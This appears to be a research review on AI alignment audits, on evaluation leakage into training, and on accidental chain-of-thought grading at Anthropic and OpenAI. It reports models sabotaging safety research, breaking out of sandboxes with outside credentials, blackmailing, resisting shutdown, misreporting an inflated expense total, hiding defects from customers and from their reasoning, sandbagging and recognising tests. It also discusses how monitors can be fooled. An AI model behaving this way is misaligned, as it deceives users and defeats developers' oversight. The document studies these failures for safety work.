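Real material helped less when the scenes were more dramatic. In an audit that gave the target a chance to prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real material. Rewriting the instructions raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material as well raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests, so it may not be possible to make an audit of such behaviour look perfectly real.

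Kissane and colleagues had no more success with sycophancy. They gave the investigator examples of what real users in unusual or vulnerable situations had written, but its messages became barely more realistic. That is a problem for the poetry audit, where the evidence is what the teacher writes.

### Changing the investigator without changing the target

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, reported a different effect of giving the investigator real material. They ran Petri with two investigators and two targets, and varied only what the investigator could read before and during the audit. In some audits it had a real codebase, and in others it had records of the target's attempts at a related benchmark and a summary of that benchmark. A panel of three judges scored each audit from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores for cheating on impossible programming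 tasks, each from about 20 audits.

| Investigator | Target | No extra material | Real codebase | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Nobody trained the targets between these audits. When Grok 4.5 was both investigator and target, the same target looked nearly clean, moderately bad or terrible depending on what the investigator had read. The fall from 4.8 to 1.3 is larger than the fall from 7.5 to 5.7 that Chen and colleagues' repair for deception produced in their held-out audit.

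Most of the increase in the last column came from the benchmark's summary. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the summary, the scores were nearly as high, probably because the investigator could learn from it what kind of cheating to provoke. When Slater and colleagues switched to Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, the records made no clear difference. The codebases Kissane and colleagues had used still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but not significantly under their own grader, which gives only a yes or no. That grader may be too coarse to detect the change, which could partly explain why Kissane and colleagues saw no effect.

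Recognition probably doesn't explain why cheating fell when the investigator had the codebase. The judges found almost no sign that the targets suspected a test. In the two pairs where cheating fell most clearly, the judges also rated the audits as more realistic with the codebase. If the targets had behaved well because they recognised a test, greater realism should have made them cheat more. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have tied the investigator to a scenario less likely to provoke cheating, or that a realistic project may encourage more careful work.

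The choice of investigator also changed how the targets compared with each other. With Grok 4.5 as the investigator, DeepSeek's model scored 5 points higher for sycophancy than Grok 4.5 did as a target. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the investigator, the gap was 2.4 points. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the codebase, Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model, though the difference was within the margin of error. Running two models through the same audit removes some sources of error, but the result may still depend on how well the investigator suits each model.

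### Separating the causes of a lower score

An audit score can fall because the target behaves better, because it recognises the audit, or because the investigator has changed. A developer can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an old model misbehaved in 10% of audited conversations and showed no sign of recognising the audit. After more training and an upgrade to the investigator, the rate falls to 2%.

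| Audit | Misbehaviour | Cause of the fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old investigator | 10% | – |
| New model, old investigator, recognition suppressed | 8% | Better conduct |
| New model, old investigator | 6% | Recognition of the audit |
| New model, new investigator | 2% | The change of investigator |

In this invented case, better conduct accounts for only two of the eight percentage points, but a developer who looked only at the first and last rows would credit the training with all eight.

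Rerunning the old investigator is easy if the developer has kept it and its instructions. Anthropic does something similar when it runs the same audits on several generations of Claude. The second row is much harder to obtain because it requires access to the model's activations and a way to suppress recognition without affecting anything else. Slater and colleagues' results also suggest that the order matters. If the new investigator suits the old model better than the new model, a developer who changed the investigator first would attribute a different share of the fall to it than one who changed it later.

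Real conversations offer another way to check whether a model's conduct has improved. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic took conversations that users had sent in as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had encouraged beliefs that seemed disconnected from reality. It removed the system prompts and had newer models answer at the same 260 points. Because the users were real, the models had fewer artificial clues that they were being audited. Anthropic thinks better results on this test probably reflect a real change, though perhaps only in conversations of this kind.

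## What AI developers report about keeping their checks out of training

Readers need to know what the target trained on to tell whether it behaves better or is just familiar with the audit. For commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, mostly in the system card released with a new model. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic describes an internal audit that works much like Petri, and in the card for Claude Opus 5 it explains how it separates its tests from training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they had sometimes accidentally let training rewards depend on a model's chain of thought.

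### Anthropic's internal audit

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to a set of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, the company audited the model in 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scored its behavior on roughly 30 dimensions.

The audit had grown to about 3,200 sessions by July 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5. The investigators ran about 1,600 scenarios twice, with Claude Mythos 5 as the judge. One investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards, and the other was a Mythos model.

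The investigator can now give the target real tools on an isolated computer, along with copies of Anthropic's code and records of its staff's sessions. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model did something destructive or reckless. Another 163 scenarios begin with real sessions that offer an especially good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. This material should make the audit harder to tell from ordinary use than if the investigator invented everything.

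The audit scores the target model on several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with misuse, misleading users, needless refusals and character traits such as warmth. A few measure how far the audit can be trusted, such as whether the target behaves consistently when a scenario is repeated and whether its reasoning matches its answers.

The judge scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finances gets a score for harmful sexual content. This makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose the target has a real chance to commit fraud in 50 of 3,200 sessions, and its score in those sessions falls from 7 to 3 after training, while every other session scores 1. The average across all sessions falls only from 1.09 to 1.03.

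### What the rule on training covers

Anthropic tries to minimise overlap between its tests and its training because overlap could make the tests less reliable. The Opus 5 card states that, except where clearly marked, no evaluation in its alignment assessment uses the "same tooling, prompts, or fine-grained scenario designs that we use during training". It adds that many of the evaluations cover behaviour that training does not directly target.

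If the statement is accurate, Anthropic did not use the audit's scores as rewards for Opus 5 or fine-tune the model on the audit's conversations, which would have been the most damaging ways to use the audit.

However, the term "fine-grained" still allows training on similar scenes. A developer could follow the rule and still train a model on reviewing an amateur's bad novel before auditing how it reviews a retired teacher's bad poems. Kutasov and colleagues' staged dilemmas might have satisfied the 2026 rule, even though they improved test results far more than results on held-out audits.

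The statement also doesn't cover using audit results to select a model version, or fixing problems that someone found by reading the audit's transcripts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 continuously during post-training and compared successive versions. The final model was slightly more condescending to users than other recent Claude models, but less so than its own earlier versions. If staff changed the training because the audit had detected condescension, the later score partly reflects that change, even though no audit conversation entered the training data.

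Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't choose which models to release by audit score alone. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5. Three weeks later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model Anthropic had tested. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low" in the Opus 5.5 card, up from "very low" in the Opus 5 card. The rating also depends on how much people rely on a model, what it has access to and how well it could conceal its actions, so a better audit score doesn't necessarily lead to a lower risk rating.

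Anthropic also broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. New scenarios are valuable because nobody has yet used them to choose a repair.

### Models that think about graders

Anthropic also examines what its models do during training. For Opus 5, it used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable claims.

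The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support. In one episode, it had to solve a visual puzzle about folding a cube. It reasoned only that B was the typical answer to such problems, then told the user that B was the only option in which the diagonals lined up. In other episodes, it inferred grading criteria and tried to satisfy those instead of doing the task.

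This habit may also matter outside training. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 5 an expense-checking task that didn't mention grading. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point out the overlap, but it reported the inflated total without doing so. A tool that translates internal activations into words produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care" at that point in the model's reasoning.

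Such translations may be wrong, and Anthropic mostly examined transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the case provides little evidence about how common the behaviour is. If the translation is right, though, it suggests that training could weaken an audit even when the audit is kept out of training. An audit's judge is also a grader, so a model that has learned to guess what graders check could do the same with a judge that was not used in its training.

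### Chains of thought exposed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases in which a model's chain of thought (CoT) was exposed to the reward. In one, an error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's chain of thought was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

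Whether exposure taught the model to hide anything depends on whether the reward changed with what the model wrote in its reasoning, and in which direction. Redwood Research argues that the incidents still make these models' reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of their intentions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. He thinks Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

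A comment on Redwood's post quotes Anthropic as saying the 8% error was limited to operating a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The commenter wondered whether the model's control over its chain of thought differs between those areas and programming. Comparing them could partly make up for not having a model trained without the error, though a habit learned on office tasks might well spread to programming and hide the difference.

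Redwood Research draws the broader lesson that developers can accidentally train on many properties they meant to hold out. For example, if they generate training exercises by the same process as their honeypots, the model may learn to recognise the honeypots. If they keep rejecting models that visibly cheat, they may end up with a model that cheats less visibly. An audit is vulnerable in the same way, because a team that needs training exercises might borrow the audit's scenario descriptions without knowing that another team uses them for the final test.

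Some of these mistakes are easy to find. Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system received. If 8% of all examples contained a chain of thought, the chance of seeing at least one would have been over 99.9%. The earlier error would have been much harder to find this way because, at a rate of 0.01%, reading 100 examples would have had only about a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000.

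An automated test could cover more of the training. The developer changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, it depends on the chain of thought. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch faulty training tasks would have taken about two weeks.

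Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It also says the incidents don't represent Anthropic's safety work as a whole, because the company's risk assessment did not rely much on a readable chain of thought.

### OpenAI's graders

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect when chains of thought had been exposed to graders (language models whose scores help determine the reward) and ran it on past training runs. It found that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models.

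OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) and concluded that it was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI first tested whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores. It compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of the grader that did not see it but had slightly different instructions, so OpenAI found no measurable effect on the rewards.

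OpenAI's other evidence was a monitorability score, which measures how well a detector can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the exposure had not affected the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at greater length.

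The rerun is valuable because it compares the model with a version of itself from a different training run. Without the rerun, a constant score could mean either that the exposure had no effect or that it lowered the score while something else in training raised it. It is still unclear which happened with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models, because it rules out a large and obvious effect. But both tests could have missed a small effect. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time, the first test would not reveal that access to the reasoning changes the verdict in another 1% of cases.

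A grader that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and even a small effect on those scores could matter in a large enough training run. OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret, but Redwood considers a hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores in that run, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the chain of thought. That could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to measure how quickly such pressure does damage.

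OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained on chains of thought. All but one of these exposed more samples than any of the released models had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded, but was less sure about rarer properties.

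For example, suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered its reward each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its reasoning would otherwise be the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. A detector might still catch the model if it tried to do damage, because the model would probably have to reason about the damaging action. But the developer would have lost an early sign that the model had the goal.

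Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying. It also thought other influences on the chain of thought might matter more than this accident. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on older models' outputs, which could pass on any tendency to omit things, and training on answers can change the reasoning that precedes them.

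### OpenAI's rule and its monitorability score

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes OpenAI's policy, which aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought" and to keep evaluating how informative they are. OpenAI promises to report the results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as reading the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy.

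OpenAI's commitment covers only pressure that is "strong" and applied "directly". It doesn't rule out weak pressure from a grader that seldom reacts to the reasoning, or indirect pressure that spills over from training on answers. Regular measurement is meant to catch the effects of both.

Guan and colleagues show how easily such a measurement can mislead. In some of their tests, they run a model 30 times on a problem as it stands and 30 times with a change that should provoke the behaviour of interest, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer. The estimated effect is

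effect = rate with the change − rate without it

If the change has no effect, a detector has nothing to find. But chance alone will make many estimates of a zero effect positive. Suppose a model answers wrongly in 9 of 30 ordinary runs and 11 of 30 changed ones. The old method counted this difference as a small effect, so it could penalize a detector for failing to flag unintentional mistakes as deliberate.

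This seems to have happened during one of OpenAI's large training runs. The monitorability score for deliberate underperformance fell late in training. Guan and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, though the lower score alone could have suggested that it had begun to hide what it was doing.

OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is clearly larger than chance would explain, and scores the detector only on the rest. By this test, fewer than a tenth of the problems showed such an effect from about step 600 of the training run onwards, so OpenAI would no longer report a score for that period. Audits have the same limitation, because once a model seldom misbehaves, its own conduct provides few cases for measuring the audit's sensitivity.

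OpenAI has released most of the tests in this suite, which lets other developers report comparable results. It has withheld some because they use private or restricted data.

### How far outsiders can check these accounts

Developers' records cover training on a scale that no outside researcher can reproduce. They also reveal mistakes that a controlled experiment on a small open model would not, such as a company exposing the reasoning of three commercial models during training before anyone noticed. But the companies decide what to measure and publish, and apart from OpenAI's one rerun, these accounts include no matching model trained without the exposure.

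Redwood Research said its verdict on OpenAI's report depended on how much it trusted the company. If it assumed that everything OpenAI left out supported the company's conclusion, the report looked very reasonable. If it ignored claims for which OpenAI gave no evidence, the case was somewhat weaker. If it assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure readers, the report was not convincing at all. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing a draft of the review, which is a reason to let outsiders comment before publication.

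Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card, along with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was honest but omitted how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the text and published the review. However, Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model and had also been the judge in the audit.

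Outside testing provides more independent evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 by starting it partway through a task in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5, according to the institute's results, which Anthropic reprinted in full. Anthropic's own audit also found Opus 5 better aligned than Mythos 5.

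The institute's tests are not fully independent, because it had worked with Anthropic on the methods for making the scenarios realistic. The institute also cautioned that all the models could tell its tests from real use when asked, so good results might not carry over.

That caution applies even more to Anthropic's later models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's system card gives little or no indication of how much this suspicion changes what the model does, or in which direction.

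The same release includes an improvement that is difficult to judge from outside. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment), where most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is strong evidence that the newer models are less inclined to break out, provided Anthropic did not train them on similar scenarios. Otherwise, the drop may partly reflect what they learned about sandbox tests.

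## Ways to use an audit's findings and keep it informative

When an audit reveals a fault in a model, the developer will want to train the fault away and still learn from the next audit. Researchers have proposed several ways to do both, but hardly anyone has tested them with an investigator agent, so most of the evidence comes from simpler detectors or from companies' own experience.

### Dividing the detectors

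A developer with several detectors can train on some and hold out the rest. This keeps direct training pressure off the held-out detectors, so their clean results still count as evidence. However, the model can't learn from the detectors that are held out. In the discussion of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, one reader asked developers not to train on anything even remotely similar to the held-out test. Subramani replied that a model might then never learn to behave well in high-stakes situations, which are the ones developers most want to test.

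Another commenter thinks OpenAI should treat the chain of thought as its main held-out check and use only alignment methods that don't alter it. That would rule out some methods the company values, such as training a model on examples of reasoning about safety rules. The commenter had seen versions of o3 from before its safety training, and the reasoning in those versions lacked the extreme repetition of odd phrases found in the later model. This difference suggests that safety training might make a model's reasoning harder to read, but doesn't prove it.

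Detectors used in training should probably have access to as much of the model's behavior as possible. Josh Levy, whom Subramani cites, notes that the detector in Baker and colleagues' experiment had access to the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, so the model could avoid detection by cheating in the code without writing about it. Levy suspects that honest work might have been easier to learn if the detector had also had access to the tool calls and code edits.

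Teams can break a division by accident, as the exposed chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI show. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) describes the stricter arrangements in its study of ten failures. The operating system blocked the study's agents from the held-out data, and their instructions never mentioned the held-out benchmark. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any result, and the system froze that description so that the agent couldn't reinterpret the method to suit its score. A company could impose the same rules on its own staff, with little work beyond setting them up.

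### Held-out checks that use different evidence

A held-out check is of little use if it misses the same things as the detector used in training. For the poetry audit, a second investigator playing a different hopeful author would be a weak check, especially with the same judge. A better one might ask the target to grade the poems with no author present, then compare that grade with what it tells the teacher. This comparison doesn't depend on a judge recognizing flattery. It would miss a target that overrates bad poems no matter who asks, so the developer would also need other checks, each validated separately.

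Checks that use different evidence aren't necessarily independent. The Aether researchers found spillover between probes and language-model detectors. Spillover can also be helpful. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an observer to judge the behaviour of an assistant, Qwen3.6-27B, with which it shared weights. This unexpectedly made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. Even a helpful change complicates comparisons over time, because a check that becomes more sensitive during training may flag more misbehaviour in a model that has not become worse.

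### Repairing the cause before penalising the symptom

If a model misbehaves because of a faulty exercise or a missing dataset, penalising the misbehaviour leaves the cause in place and trains the model against the detector. Fixing the cause avoids both problems, but finding it takes time and extra training runs.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They found that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model without their repairs, which counted against the first two explanations. When they suspect a training exercise, they train with and without it and compare the results. They then look for a repair that also improves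 results on a check unlike the training data, apply it in a large training run and watch for unexpected effects. This is now Anthropic's standard process.

Removing bad examples does not repair the exercise that produced them. Subramani cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model was trained on the output of another model that had learned to cheat. Although the cheating had been filtered out, the new model still learned to cheat and became misaligned. The remaining examples may have carried traces of the habit that the filter couldn't detect.

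Another method, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the request and is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. The method needs no detector, so it cannot make one less informative. But it may increase misbehaviour during training, which makes Subramani a little uneasy.

Sometimes the behavior an audit finds is the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as one trick for getting past a model's refusals. They treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a sign of a much broader failure.

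### Turning a finding into a principle

Subramani suggests that the judge describe any misbehaviour it finds at several levels of generality, and that the developer train on a principle drawn from those descriptions. In the poetry case, the narrowest description is that the target praised bad poems after the teacher mentioned his late wife. A broader one is that sympathy changed the target's opinion of the work. The principle might be that people need an honest assessment before they risk their savings. The developer could then train the model on advice about a restaurant lease or a friend's business plan, and reserve cases about amateur poets for the audit.

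This protects against a model learning only what the audit looks like. The best evidence for it is Kutasov and colleagues' training on ethical advice, which improved the model's results on a held-out audit but worked well only with carefully rewritten responses.

A model might also learn to recite a principle without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that did better on open-ended questions about Claude's constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training had done more than teach them to repeat the text. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A held-out check on a principle therefore needs to test the model's behavior, because its answers about its values may be misleading.

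### Checking during training

An audit at the end of training may find a fault when little time or money is left to fix it. Checks during training let the developer return to an earlier version and narrow down when the fault began. Anthropic first ran an alignment assessment during training with Claude 4, which is how it noticed the model's blackmail behavior.

Each look at the check's results also lets staff choose between versions or change the training. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a model, all of which flatter in 10% of conversations, and tests each in 100 new conversations scored by a perfect judge. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will score 5% or lower. If the team keeps that version and reports its score, it will claim to have at least halved the flattery, though the true rate is still 10%. If the team also adjusts the training data after each look, the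 model may gradually fit the particular scenarios in the check.

Statisticians have studied the general form of this problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse held-out data more safely. The analyst queries the data through a program. If the training and held-out results roughly agree, the program reports only the training result. If they differ by more than a set margin, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the held-out data's peculiarities.

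This works only a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so twice as much data allows roughly four times as many. The theory also fits audits poorly, because people write the scenarios by hand rather than drawing them at random from real use. The added noise would not correct a judge that makes the same mistake in every scenario.

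A simpler approach is to write two sets of scenarios, use one during training, and open the other only once, at the end. If the model fails the final set and the team repairs the model, it needs new scenarios for the next final test. This becomes a lot of work if a model fails repeatedly, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to reuse the old set.

### Recalibrating the audit afterwards

If training has lowered a detector's scores but the scores still separate good conduct from bad, the developer can recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold for a flag, as the Aether researchers suggested. To choose the new threshold, the developer needs examples of the trained model's conduct that it knows to be good or bad.

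The right threshold also depends on which models the developer uses for comparison. Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on three saboteurs and two harmless models. Fine-tuning had made all five more erratic than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of the saboteurs had average scores no worse than the harmless models. A threshold based on Sonnet 4.5's scores would have flagged all five models, including the two harmless ones.

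No threshold on the averages could have solved this, but the individual transcripts contained the evidence. The judge had nearly always scored the sabotage correctly, and averaging about 2,100 transcripts hid those scores. The auditing agent, working alone, identified only one saboteur. Bowman found the other two within the two hours allowed by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Before changing a threshold, a developer should therefore check whether the audit's summary of its results hides evidence in individual transcripts.

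### Testing the audit with planted behaviours

A developer can test directly whether an audit still works by planting known behaviours in copies of the model. Before the repair, the developer makes 20 copies, plants a different behaviour in each and counts how many the audit finds. After the repair, they use the same data to plant the same 20 behaviours in copies of the repaired model, then repeat the audit.

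A separate test should confirm that each behaviour is as strong as it was the first time. Otherwise, the audit might miss some behaviours only because the planting worked less well. The developer should also include copies with nothing planted, to measure false alarms, and should not tell the people reading the results which copies are which. The human teams in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) also worked blind.

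Suppose the audit finds 16 of the 20 behaviours before the repair and 11 afterwards, so its estimated sensitivity falls from 80% to 55%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92% before the repair and 34% to 74% afterwards. The interval for the change runs from a gain of 4 percentage points to a loss of 49, so the repair may have badly weakened the audit or not weakened it at all.

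With 80 behaviours and the same two rates, the interval for the drop would run from about 11 to 38 points, which would be good evidence of damage. Auditing the same 20 models four times each would be less informative, because an investigator often gets the same result each time it looks for a given behaviour. The seven out of ten that Anthropic reports for its probing agent is also imprecise, with an interval from about 40% to 89%.

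Because both audits use the same behaviours, the developer can learn more by comparing the two results for each behaviour. If five behaviours went from found to missed and none went the other way, luck alone would move all five in that direction only once in 32 cases.

The answer affects how far to trust a clean result. In the earlier example, in which half of 1,000 models were aligned and the audit flagged 5% of those by mistake, a model with a clean result had an 83% chance of being aligned. Assuming the repair did not change how many models were aligned, that chance falls to 68% with a sensitivity of 55%, and ranges from 59% to 79% across the interval from 34% to 74%.

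A more thorough test would also vary the strength of each behaviour. The developer might fine-tune copies of the model to flatter users in 5%, 20% and 50% of conversations, and record the lowest rate that the audit detects. A repaired model's flattery is likely to be rarer or subtler than the original's, so an audit that finds the 50% version could still miss it. Each extra rate requires another fine-tuned copy, which is expensive for a large model. No developer appears to have published a full comparison of an audit's sensitivity before and after training on its findings.

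### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Planting a behaviour usually means training a model intensively on one subject, which leaves traces that ordinary training might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of models before and after such training. The differences revealed the subject of the training in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The traces were readable even when the researchers compared a model with a planted behaviour to one that had not yet been trained to chat, so the changes from chat training did not hide them. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the behaviour.

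Detection also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that an activation oracle's success varied greatly between training methods, even when the models showed the behaviour equally strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues, who saw similar differences, recommend testing audit tools on models made in many ways, because nobody knows which of these models will best resemble a future model with real faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests judging models with planted behaviours by several criteria, including whether their activations and chains of thought look natural.

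In Treutlein and colleagues' test, some kinds of questioning got the saboteurs to admit their aims, but might not work on a model whose aims had developed differently. The saboteurs also misbehaved outside the settings they had trained on, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But fine-tuning can also make planted faults harder to find, as the test's harmless but erratic models showed. Overall, an audit's sensitivity to planted behaviours is probably closer to an upper limit on its sensitivity to natural ones than to an estimate of it.

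Planting a behaviour after the repair has a further problem. If the repair taught the target to flatter only outside audits, training it to flatter openly may undo that lesson. The audit would easily find the planted flattery and still miss the original habit.

### The experiment proposed for AuditBench

Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the behaviour before the repair. A reader of Subramani's essay proposed an experiment that does this with AuditBench's models. Researchers would train the models against one detection method, then measure how much the behaviour decreases and how much sensitivity the other methods lose.

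The table gives invented results for one model that flatters its users.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with flattery | 60% | 20% |
| Share of them that the audit used in training detects | 80% | 30% |
| Share that a held-out probe detects | 70% | 65% |
| Share that a held-out judge detects | 75% | 25% |

The training has removed two-thirds of the flattery, but the audit now misses it in 14% of all conversations, up from 12%. The held-out judge has lost as much sensitivity as the audit, 50 percentage points, so it would be a poor way to check whether the training worked. The probe detects flattery almost as well as before, and now misses it in 7% of all conversations, down from 18%.

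The researchers would need to measure the flattery without using any of the methods under test. They could use AuditBench's own scenarios, which were written to bring out each known behaviour. A full version would train each of the 56 models against each of Sheshadri and colleagues' 13 sets of tools, which would take 728 training runs. Auditing every result 16 times with every set would take more than 150,000 audits. A useful first version could use a dozen models and train against two or three methods. The Aether researchers have made similar measurements for cheating on programming problems, but not with an investigator agent.

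*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows why both measurements matter. Researchers taught GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to hide product defects from customers and to keep signs of this out of its chain of thought. They then trained it further with a method meant to make the reasoning informative again. After this further training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of responses about defective products, down from 55.6%, and a detector that read the reasoning caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

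Multiplying these figures shows that the detector caught a denial in about 22% of responses before the training and 23% afterwards. The share of responses with an undetected denial fell from about 34% to under 2%, but someone who saw only the number of correct flags would have missed this change.

### Can developers learn by trial and error?

Some critics doubt that developers can improve their methods by repeatedly training against a detector and checking the result. When the flags disappear, the developer usually can't tell whether the model has improved or the training has destroyed the signal. Unlike a failed repair to an oil leak, which soon becomes visible, training that hides a fault may produce the same results as training that fixes it. These critics consider this close to the central difficulty of making AI systems safe, and they think further rounds of training do nothing to solve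 it.

People who favour this kind of research accept that they must constantly question their own results. Independent checks help, because a repair that only hides a fault from one detector may leave it visible to another. Testing on models with planted behaviours helps more, because the developer knows what is there to find. A team could try several repairs on these models, reject those that only hide the behaviour, and use the others on the real model.

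This works only if the planted models respond to training much as the real one does. A team that tries enough repairs on the same planted models will start to find repairs that suit those models in particular, so it should keep some planted models in reserve. The approach is weakest for a fault that no detector has ever caught, because nobody would know what to plant.
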